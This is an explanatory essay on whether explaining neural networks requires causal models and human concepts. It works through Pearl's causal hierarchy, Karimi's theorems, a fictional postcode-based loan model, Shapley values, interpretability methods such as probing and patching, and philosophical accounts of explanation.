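# Causal models and human concepts as requirements for explaining machine learning models

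## Why is full access to a neural network not yet an explanation of it?

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple operations. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an output, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. The intermediate numbers that each layer produces for a particular input are called activations. In symbols, the input is a₀ = x, layer l computes aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the activations of the last layer are the output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs fit the data, which makes the network a learned model.

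Explainable AI, or interpretability, tries to account for what neural networks do. Anyone with a network's file can read every weight, record every activation, change any of them and rerun the network, whereas a biologist has to infer the workings of a cell from partial measurements. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe the situation as "something of a paradox": networks are closed, deterministic systems, so anyone can derive an output by working through the arithmetic, but doing so does not show whether the network is robust to a certain kind of input, treats all groups fairly, or is safe to deploy.

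Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same observation about image recognition. People understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, and although researchers have all of them, they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to how little the trained network can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play; nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 parameters. The shrunken versions were no more readable than the originals, so size is only part of the problem. That finding has held up better than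 the paper's general pessimism, which predates most current methods.

Beisbart and Räz (2022) review the philosophical literature on the problem in *Philosophy of science at sea*, and two obstacles stand out. First, the computation has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. Second, even a scientist who has the parameters cannot easily match the activity of the neurons to features that people recognise in the data, and having more time would not help with this.

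Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose argument Beisbart and Räz discuss, hold that one can already explain a neural network's outputs by treating it as a network of causes. On their view, this explanation is very hard to understand, and a further step, which they call interpretation, makes it easier. Beisbart and Räz find this stipulative, because computer scientists who ask for an explanation do not think they already have one. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Both sides agree that the network's arithmetic is available and that people who have it still cannot answer their questions about the network.

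### The world, the network and the single output

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sorts requests for explanation by what they ask about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world that produced the data. "How do the layers of the trained network turn an application into a score?" is a question about the network. A rejected applicant who wants to know how to change the result is asking about one output. Developers tend to ask how the network works, while people affected by its outputs tend to ask why they got a particular result, so an answer that satisfies one group may be useless to the other.

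Causation can even run in opposite directions in the network and in the world. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's input always causes its prediction but rarely causes the attribute the model is meant to predict. For example, when a classifier labels photographs of faces as smiling or not, the pixels cause the label, but the person's smile helped to produce the pixels.

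Much confusion comes from switching between these objects without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes one such switch in applied business research. Analysts use a tool that describes how a model's prediction varies with some feature, then write about how the real outcome varies with it, usually without acknowledging the change. For example, "the predicted default rate falls with age" becomes "older people default less". The second sentence may be true, but inspecting the model cannot establish it without further evidence about how the model relates to the world.

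### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on

If the gas is connected (1), the knob is on high (3), the igniter is pressed (1) and the meat is on (1), the rules give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat (3). The first four values come from outside the model. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) write a model of this type as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of outside variables, V is the set of variables the model determines, F contains one function for each variable in V, and P(U)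 gives the probabilities of the outside values.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally fixes it and leaving every other rule alone. For example, do(flame = 1) sets the flame to low, as if the cook had lit it with kerosene and a match. The meat comes out rare (1), but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame changes its effects and not its causes. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare". Checking it means keeping the outside values of the actual case, making the intervention and recomputing the other variables.

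*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges causal questions on three rungs. The lowest is association, written P(y | x), such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price. Past sales cannot answer that question, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions. The highest is counterfactuals, such as what Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual earnings and the two years he spent there. Answers on a higher rung also settle the questions below it, but not the reverse. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung are almost always insufficient to answer questions on higher rungs.

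Even a perfect experiment may not answer the counterfactual questions on the top rung. In a made-up drug trial, half of the patients on the drug recover, and so do half of those on the placebo. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial figures are the same in both cases, but a patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it only in the first.

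Anyone with a network's file can run it twice on the same input and change one activation the second time, which nobody can do with a patient's illness. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that someone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal fact about them, and Karimi accordingly treats a network's layers as variables in a causal model whose outside variables are the properties of the input. At the level of individual numbers, then, we can answer questions on all three rungs of the causal hierarchy, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Full access therefore already supplies an exact causal model, yet people are still dissatisfied with it as an explanation.

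Full access lets a researcher look up any single number in a neural network, but it does not by itself show how the network produces a behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of activations predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the pattern changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has found an effect under the tested conditions, but has not shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability researchers often report associations as if they were evidence about interventions or counterfactuals. Having the weights makes better evidence available,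 but does not prevent researchers from overstating the evidence they collect.

### A loan model that takes only a postcode

In a fictional example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from a district called North and half from a poorer one called South. The lender's network takes only the postcode as input, and it approves everyone from North and nobody from South.

| District | Higher income | Lower income | Network's decision |
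|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | approve |
| South | 100 | 400 | refuse |

In the records, the network approves 400 of the 500 higher-income applicants (80 per cent) and 100 of the 500 lower-income ones (20 per cent), so income is a good predictor of its decision.

If we overwrite the income in every file with the higher figure and leave the postcodes alone, the network approves the same 500 people as before. It also approves the same 500 if we use the lower figure. So P(approve | higher income) is 0.8, but P(approve | do(higher income)) and P(approve | do(lower income)) are both 0.5. Setting every postcode to North raises approvals to 100 per cent. The counterfactuals for a single person follow the same pattern. A lower-income applicant from South whom the network refused would still have been refused with a higher income and the same postcode, but she would have been approved with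 a North postcode.

A pay rise could still get her the loan, because people who earn more sometimes move to better districts. That effect works through the housing market, so it belongs to a causal model of the world. The network's own causal model has only two variables, postcode and decision. "Earn more" might therefore be good advice, but it would still be false to say that the network refused her because of her income. None of this settles whether income affects repayment, which is a question about borrowers.

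The same split appears in Shapley values, a popular family of explanation tools that divide the credit for an output among the inputs. To compute them, one reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far each shifts the expected output, and averages these shifts over all possible orders. The difficulty is deciding how to fill in the inputs that are still hidden. For an approved applicant from North with a higher income, the expected output starts at 0.5 and ends at 1. If the analyst fills in hidden inputs using the correlations in the data, revealing income first raises the expectation to 0.8, and revealing it second adds nothing. Income therefore gets a credit of (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15, and postcode gets 0.35. If the analyst instead sets income by intervention, the expectation stays at 0.5 until the postcode is revealed, so income gets zero and postcode gets the full 0.5.

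The usual names for the two options come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same distinction. An attribution that is true to the model credits only the features that the model uses, while one that is true to the data also credits inputs correlated with them. Someone studying patterns among applicants might reasonably want the second kind, but it could mislead someone asking what the lender's network does, because it gives 0.15 of the credit to a variable that the network never receives.

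### What counts as explaining

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation fits this case closely. Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation should show both that an outcome was to be expected and which conditions determine that outcome rather than the alternatives, so that it answers what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the idea with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge, gives the strength of the field, and also what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, taking birth-control pills does not explain why a man has not become pregnant, because he would not have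 become pregnant without them.

Such an explanation needs a generalisation, E = f(C), that stays true under at least some interventions on C, though the range can be narrow. For example, Hooke's law gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back, but it no longer holds if the spring is stretched until it breaks. A generalisation that holds under a wider range of interventions lets us answer more what-if questions, and to that extent explains more.

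By this standard, a printout of the arithmetic behind one refusal is not enough. It shows how the network computed the refusal, but not which multiplications would have altered the decision if they had been changed. Access to the running network is better, because one can try any change and see what happens. But each run answers only one what-if question, and a person who asks about fairness wants to know which kinds of change matter and for what range of applicants the answer holds. Some philosophers complain that interventionists have little to say about what makes their counterfactuals true. This complaint has less force for a network than for a wire or an economy, because the network's program and weights determine what would happen under every change to its parts.

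An explanation can also fail by describing the wrong process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. It comes in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information about it. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, so it depends on the audience. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful.

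In the loan case, "we refused you because your income is low" is highly plausible, since lenders care about income and most refused applicants have low incomes, but it is unfaithful. The faithful explanation, "we refused you because of your postcode", may strike the applicant as absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge then has no reason to look further.

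Researchers have proposed two requirements for turning access into explanation. The first is a causal model. Karimi argues that questions about data, models and decisions are all causal, and that a method answers them correctly only to the extent that it captures the causal model of the system. The network's raw arithmetic is already a causal model of it, so many who share this outlook look for a far smaller model whose interventions have matching effects, a relation known as causal abstraction. The second requirement is a concept map, which links the variables of a model or its data to concepts a person already has. Bjøru and colleagues include one in their framework because they hold that an explanation must be understandable to the person receiving it as well as faithful to the model. Karimi accepts much of this, arguing that even a perfect causal model over pixels would be unhelpful until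 someone translated it into higher-level terms.

An account can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A full record of a network's arithmetic is a causal model, but it is not expressed in concepts that people use. The explanation "Your income is low" uses concepts that every applicant knows, but it gives a false cause. It remains to test whether an account without a causal model can ever explain a learned model, and whether an account with one must also use terms its audience already knows.

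## Does explaining a learned model require a causal model?

Karimi argues that explaining a learned model requires a causal model. The many methods for explaining AI systems often disagree, and many people blame this on the lack of a correct explanation to compare them with. Karimi replies that there is a correct explanation, which is whatever follows from the system's causal model. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions, places each on a rung of Pearl's hierarchy, and offers two theorems about what it takes to answer them all.

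| Question | Subject | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | data | association |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | data | association |
| How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | network | intervention |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms function? | network | intervention |
| Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input? | one decision | counterfactual |
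| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | one decision | counterfactual |

Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches the true causal model's predictions. An answer about the data must match the true distribution and the factors that generate it. An answer about the network must give the right effects of changing its inputs or internal parts, and an answer about one decision must give the right output for a changed input in that particular case.

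By the sufficiency theorem, anyone with full access to the true causal model M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩ of the process that generated the data can answer all six questions. The theorem assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop, that there are no unmeasured common causes, and that the outside variables are well defined. The proof covers each question in turn. Running the outside values through the functions in F, weighted by P(U), gives the distribution of the data, and U and F are the factors that generate the data. Following the functions from input to output shows what each internal variable contributes. For a single decision, one works out which outside values u fit the observed case, changes the input to x′ and recomputes the output.

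In the necessity theorem, Karimi concludes that a rival model M̂ that differs from M in at least one function or in P(U) must fail to answer at least one of the six questions accurately and completely. The proof assumes that the questions form a "separating family", which means that at least one question has different answers for any two different causal models in the class under study. If M̂ answered all six correctly, it would agree with M on all six, which the assumption rules out.

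### What the theorems establish

Sufficiency is true almost by definition. A correct answer is whatever M predicts, so anyone who has M has the correct answers. Pearl's framework already included the mathematical result that a causal model determines answers on all three rungs. A complete answer in this sense also need not be illuminating. A printout of every operation in a network would be a complete answer to "How do the model's internal mechanisms function?", even though people already found such printouts unsatisfying.

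The necessity claim nearly restates the separating-family assumption, which says that any two different models disagree on some question. If one model answers every question correctly, any other model must get at least one wrong. The argument uses no premise about explanation, so its interest depends on whether any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions.

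Karimi defends the assumption with pairs of models that fit the same observations but have an arrow pointing in opposite directions. Intervening on one of the two variables distinguishes them. But two models can also have the same arrows and different functions. Let U be an unobserved fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and compare Y = U with Y = 1 − U. Every observation, experiment and counterfactual about Y comes out the same under both models, because they differ only in which face of the coin is labeled 1. Karimi could exclude such duplicates from the class. Alternatively, Karimi could count the labels as part of a correct answer, since the definition compares outcomes at a specific outside value u. In that case the theorem requires knowledge that makes no difference to any explanation.

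The question about underlying factors raises a similar problem. Karimi's definition requires the generating factors to match those in M, but according to a note to the proof, models with the same observational distribution give the same answer. If the definition is right, the answer to "What underlying factors generate the data?" is more or less the causal model, so obviously nobody can give that answer without the model.

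The theorem also has a more practical limitation. It guarantees that a wrong causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one question, but that may not be a question anyone asked. Suppose an analyst at the postcode lender believes that living in North raises people's incomes, when in fact people with higher incomes move to North. The analyst's model is wrong about the housing market and gives the wrong answer about what a pay rise would do. But it still gives the right answer about whether the network would have approved a refused applicant if her file had listed a North postcode. To show that explaining *any* output requires the true causal model, Karimi would have to prove that a wrong model fails on every question, which this example disproves.

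Karimi's stated position is milder than the theorem. Karimi holds that questions about explanation are causal, and that causal models with explicit functions are one principled way to answer them. A rival framework, potential outcomes, compares what would happen to the same person under different treatments without modelling the mechanism in between. Karimi accepts that it works well for estimating the average effect on mood of sleeping eight hours rather than four, but finds it less suited to working out what a particular person's mood would have been today after more sleep. Neither theorem rules out explanations that cite no causes, because Karimi defines a correct answer in causal terms from the start.

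### A model of the world or a model of the network

Both theorems are about the process that generated the data, but two of the six questions are about how the network works. For those two, Karimi argues that without causal information an analyst can only estimate P(Y | X) from observations, and that a hidden common cause or reversed causation may distort the estimate. Epidemiologists face this problem, but someone who has the network's file does not, because they can set the input and observe the output, and the output cannot cause the input.

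Questions about the network need a causal model, but anyone with the network's file already has one. Karimi describes tracing a network's internal mechanisms as a successful and exact case of causal discovery, with the drawback that it leaves people with billions of parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that having a causal model of the network does not mean the network has learned a causal model of its training data.

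An explanation needs a causal model of the world when the question is about changing a person's circumstances rather than the data in their file, as with the pay rise in the postcode example. Karimi discusses the advice "If your education level were higher, your loan would be approved." Getting a degree takes years and affects salary, so an applicant who follows this advice will also have a different age and income when they reapply.

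Explanations based on concepts that influence one another also depend on the causal model assumed. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models of the concepts can both fit the data yet produce opposite explanations of the same network, and that both explanations can even appear certain. Inspecting the network won't reveal which causal model is right, because the models differ in their assumptions about how the concepts are related in the world.

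Karimi also uses causal models to criticise LIME, a popular tool that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs for the perturbed inputs. LIME changes each feature independently, so it may run a loan network on a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Karimi considers the resulting weights unreliable because they reflect the network's arbitrary behaviour on cases that do not occur in reality. This criticism is fair if the user wants to know how the network treats realistic applicants, but a user looking for ways to break the network may need to know how it behaves on impossible ones.

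### An ideal that nobody can reach

Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and presents the theorems as an ideal, comparing the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier. That classifier has the lowest error rate anyone could achieve by knowing the true probabilities. We rarely have access to it, but it defines the limit of what prediction can achieve. In Karimi's view, the true causal model defines the limit for explanation, and practical methods are attempts to approximate that model.

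The comparison only partly works. We can rank two ordinary classifiers by counting their mistakes on labelled examples, even if we know nothing about the optimal one. We can't rank two causal models this way if they fit the same observations equally well. Experiments can help, and we can run the ones we need on a network but often not on people or economies. Karimi's ideal is therefore a usable standard for explanations of networks, but much less so for explanations of the world.

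Karimi concedes that the proposal exchanges one hard problem for another. Methods that infer a causal model from data usually assume no hidden common causes. The number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several models may fit even unlimited data. Karimi would still rather researchers worked openly on this problem than produced more explanation methods that they have no rigorous way to evaluate.

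Karimi also allows that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on its purpose. This seems right, but it means that the true causal model is not necessary in the ordinary sense, since some people can get what they want from an explanation without it.

Karimi also describes an objection to the form of causal models, but does not claim to resolve it. People often reason with intuitive theories. In everyday physics, for example, they think about objects, forces and friction, and ask questions such as "What if this object hadn't been there?" A causal model with a fixed list of variables and a function for each can't easily represent that question, because removing an object changes which variables there are. Karimi suggests that layered causal models might help, but acknowledges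 critics who think explanation needs different tools, such as probabilistic programs. The objection is stronger against this notation for causal knowledge than against the requirement that an explanation answer what-if questions correctly, because a person who imagines the scene without the object is still asking what would have happened.

### Two coins that no experiment can tell apart

Karimi has good reason to hold that counterfactual questions, like the one about the made-up drug trial, can't be answered from experimental results alone. Let U be the unseen result of a fair coin flip, scored 0 or 1, and let an experimenter set X to 0 or 1 without regard to U. In one causal model, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

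| X | U | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever value the experimenter chooses for X, Y is 1 half the time in both models. A million trials would not distinguish them.

If X was 0 and Y was 1 in a single trial, we can ask what Y would have been had X been 1. The first step is to work out the outside values from what happened, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls abduction. Both models imply that U was 1. With X set to 1 and U unchanged, the model Y = U gives 1 and the model Y = X xor U gives 0.

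The two coin models are the ends of a continuous range. Suppose a fraction λ of trials follow Y = X xor U, the rest follow Y = U, and nothing observable shows which trials are which. The experimental results are the same for every λ. After a trial with X = 0 and Y = 1, the probability that Y would still have been 1 had X been 1 is 1 − λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) works with families of models like this, which give the same results for every observation and intervention but imply different counterfactuals.

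### Why a deterministic network is different

The coins are difficult to explain because U is hidden and the function is unknown, whereas someone explaining a network usually knows both. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a simple network has no source of randomness besides its input, so a particular input and intervention together determine every activation and the output.

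Suppose a network computes one of the two coin functions from inputs X and U, and its log records X = 0, U = 1 and Y = 1. To find out what Y would have been had X been 1, we run the network on X = 1 and U = 1. If the coin were hidden, even a million trials could not settle this. Abduction is trivial here because the log contains the outside values. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also handles counterfactuals by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network.

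The problem can return with language models, which usually choose each piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks a language model for its favourite colour, gets "Blue", and wonders what it would have answered if asked for its favourite food. At temperature zero, the model is at least approximately a function from prompt to answer, and everyone agrees that asking it the food question shows what it would have answered.

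Researchers disagree about how to infer what a model would have answered to a different prompt at higher temperatures. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues represent the random draws explicitly, in a way that favours counterfactual answers close to the original one. Their method requires access to the sampling code. Beckers criticises this work and treats the draws as pure chance, so the original answer carries no information about the answer to a different prompt, and running the model repeatedly on the new prompt gives the right distribution. Beckers also argues that favouring close answers hinders explanation, because to explain an answer we look for a small change in the prompt that produces a very different one.

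As in the coin problem, the disagreement is over whether there is a U to hold fixed. A developer who saved the random number generator's seed could hold U fixed, but the resulting counterfactual would partly depend on how a programmer implemented the draw. For most explanations of a language model's behaviour, Beckers's simpler reading seems better.

### What common methods give evidence for

Anyone who has the model file for a deterministic network can answer counterfactual questions about it, which are the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, but many explanation methods don't go that far. Joshi and colleagues sort these methods by the evidence they produce. Their list of method families omits counterfactual explanations, but they classify the question of whether a particular output would have differed under another prompt as counterfactual.

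| Method | What the researcher does | Rung | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | trains a small classifier to predict a concept from activations | association | the concept is decodable from that layer |
| Feature attribution | scores each input feature by its influence on the output | association | the output is sensitive to the feature near this input |
| Ablation | switches off part of the network, for example by setting it to zero | intervention | that part affects the behaviour on the tested inputs |
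| Patching | copies an activation from one run into another | intervention | the copied activation can shift the output on the tested inputs |
| Counterfactual explanation | looks for a small change of input that changes the output | counterfactual | this output would have differed with that input |

The postcode lender shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses a property. Its network receives no income data, but a probe that guesses "higher income" whenever the activations indicate North, and "lower income" otherwise, is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. Income can be decoded from the network but plays no part in its decisions. Joshi and colleagues cite two similar results for real models. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that probes can reach high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy does not correlate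 with how much the model's task depends on the property.

Joshi and colleagues' placement of feature attribution on the lowest rung is debatable. They put it there because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. But LIME changes a network's inputs and records the effect on its output, and elsewhere Joshi and colleagues classify changes to a prompt as interventions. It would be more consistent to say that these methods give interventional evidence about the network's behaviour near one input, and at best associational evidence about the world. Some of the methods give even weaker evidence about the network. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier is supposedly most sensitive to, can stay much the same after researchers randomise the network's parameters.

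Patching gives stronger evidence. A common test case is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The researcher runs the network on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one with the names altered, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied over from the clean run. Let g be the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Asiaee defines the recovery from the patch as

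(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. If g is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after the patch, the recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Researchers usually average this over many prompts. A high average means that copying the activation restores most of the behaviour on similar prompts. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a high average does not show that the network needs this component or that no other component would work as well.

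Ablation can also make a component that matters seem irrelevant. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises two problems with methods that change one part of a network and watch the output, one of which is overdetermination. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, switching off only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

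The other problem is that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose component A raises B from 1 to 2, and the network answers "yes" whenever B is above 0. Setting B to 0 changes the answer, but switching off A only lowers B to 1, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who finds that B depends on A and that the answer depends on B cannot assume that the answer depends on A.

Joshi and colleagues classify patching as an intervention rather than a counterfactual, even when the question is about one particular run. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that the researcher must first infer the hidden factors behind the original run, and that patching skips this step. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, because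 the input and the weights fix the whole run. There are no hidden factors to infer, and the patched run shows exactly what would have happened. Their caution is justified for stronger claims, such as that layer 5 encodes location, or that the same patch would work on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them to see how often researchers overstate their findings. In about half, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the evidence supports. This figure is rough because the study was a pilot with an informal sample, and a language model made the initial annotations under human oversight. The result also depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, which the researchers who used them may not have intended.

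### How much a counterfactual explanation tells an applicant

Counterfactual explanations reach the top rung, but they may not tell people everything about why they got a result. Suppose a network rejects a loan application from a woman who earns 28,000 a year, and the lender tells her that the network would have approved her at 30,000. Whether this gives her causal understanding depends on what counts as a cause. On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while the other variables keep their values. The income field meets this definition, so if she concludes that her recorded income caused the refusal, she is correct.

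Often no single change is enough to alter the decision, so the explanation lists several that work together, such as a higher income and a lower debt. We can treat the pair as one variable. Intervening on the pair changes the decision, so the pair is a cause and each field is part of a cause. It seems to follow that every correct counterfactual explanation conveys some causal information about the network.

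This reasoning also requires that restoring any one of the changed fields brings back the refusal. Otherwise, a field that does nothing could count as part of a cause. Suppose the postcode lender adds an income field that its network multiplies by zero. Changing the postcode and income together turns a refusal into an approval, so the pair meets Woodward's definition even though income has no effect. An exact search for the smallest change ensures that every changed field is needed, because an unnecessary change would add distance, but an approximate search may not.

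The larger problem is that the search can leave out causes. Suppose the network would also have approved the woman on an income of 28,000 if her file had recorded a different ethnicity. By Woodward's definition, both income and ethnicity are causes of the refusal, but a search for the nearest change may return only the extra 2,000 of income. Some tools never suggest changes to protected attributes, because people can't act on them, so these tools are certain to miss the effect of ethnicity. A dishonest lender could also hide that effect by choosing a measure of distance on which any change of ethnicity counts as very large. The woman would receive accurate advice but would not learn the fact that gives her grounds to contest the decision.

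One remedy is to give applicants two lists, one of every cause and one of practical advice. Finding the causes means intervening on each field and each group of fields, which requires only the network. The advice also requires some knowledge of the world, because a change that is easy to make in a file may be impossible for the applicant, or may bring other changes with it.

Compiling the complete list takes a lot of computation. A network with 20 yes-or-no fields has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 groups of fields to test for each applicant, and each further field doubles the number. A lender could manage this for a small loan model and let applicants search the results for the field they are worried about. Nobody could compute the list for a photograph with thousands of pixels, let alone read it, so anyone who explains the photograph's label has to decide which causes to leave out.

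## Can a learned model be explained without citing causes?

Karimi's theorems do not settle whether an explanation must cite causes. Philosophers of science have several accounts of explanation, some of which do not mention causes. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) consider four of the best-known accounts and argue that neural networks are explainable under all of them.

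Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to sort mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers and puts each image into one of four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. Suppose it labels one patient's image "dense".

| Account | What an explanation contains | Applied to the mammogram classifier |
|---|---|---|
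| Deductive-nomological | a valid deduction of the event from particular facts and at least one law, or a law-like statement | the pixel values, the weights and the rule that the most probable category wins together entail "dense" |
| Inductive-statistical | a statistical law and particular facts that make the event probable | the training procedure and the training images make it probable that the network's labels are accurate |
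| Causal-mechanical | the causal processes and interactions that led to the event | the image passes through the layers, whose units send signals to one another until the last layer gives "dense" |
| New mechanist | parts and activities that together produce the event regularly, with no gaps | a diagram of the units and layers and what each one does, from image to label |

Erasmus and colleagues also claim that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is, just as a deduction from a million premises is still a deduction. If people can't follow it, they have an explanation but lack understanding, which depends on who they are and what they know. They then need an *interpretation*, a second explanation made from the first that is easier to understand.

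Suppose a network has learned to compute the absolute value |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers. Someone who only cares about positive inputs can use a simpler explanation, that the network returns its input unchanged. This interpretation is local because it covers only some of the inputs. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. LIME's weighted sums are both local and approximate.

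This separates two complaints that people often treat as one, but it requires little of an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an explanation of why salt dissolved that includes the irrelevant premise that someone had put a hex on it. They agree that the premise makes the explanation much worse, but they still count it as an explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, thinks that showing that some reasoning about a network has the deductive-nomological form is not useful in itself, because philosophers already know of poor explanations with that form. This seems right, since people who were dissatisfied with a printout of the network's arithmetic will not be more satisfied to learn that it is a valid deduction.

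### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that opaque networks are explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because something produced every output. The claim is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues mean descriptions, so Páez argues against each of the four accounts on that reading.

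One argument against the deductive account, made by Páez, is that we cannot know which weights in the hidden layers produced the label, because many different settings would fit the training data about equally well. But although the training data do not determine the weights, anyone with the network's file can read them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list the learned weights among what researchers know exhaustively. Páez's argument works only for people without the file, such as customers who use a company's model over the internet.

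Páez's point about laws is stronger. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely list particular facts. A description of one network's weights looks like such a list. Páez weakens the point elsewhere in the chapter by saying that a trained model resembles a law because it covers infinitely many inputs. But even a rule that covers every possible mammogram is about one artefact. Erasmus and colleagues could count the weights as particular facts instead, but then the only general premises left would be the rules of arithmetic, which are not laws of nature. The deduction would still be valid, but it would be a calculation rather than the kind of explanation Hempel had in mind.

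Páez's objection to the inductive-statistical account is that a network's reliability does not explain how it reached a particular label. In testing, the mammogram network agreed with experts 87 per cent of the time on whether tissue was dense. That is a reason to trust the label "dense", but it does not show what in this image led the network to assign it. Erasmus and colleagues use the account to explain the network's accuracy rather than how it reached a particular label.

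Páez thinks the two remaining accounts apply to networks only by analogy. The causal-mechanical account is about physical processes, such as sound waves, that carry their structure through space and time, but a network's "signals" are numbers in a formula. Real causal processes do occur in the computer's chips, but each run of a program may use different physical parts, so describing those parts would not help anyone understand the network.

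### Learned models as mathematical objects

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) develops the idea that a network is not the kind of thing that contains causes. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and functions are abstract. A network is also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification that particular computers carry out.

The distinction matters when a computer malfunctions. Suppose a memory fault makes the hospital's computer print "fatty" for an image that the network maps to "dense". The fault is an ordinary cause, and it explains the printout. But the explanation of why the network maps this image to "dense" is the same on every computer that works properly. Buijsman concludes that, strictly speaking, there are causes in the machine but not in the network.

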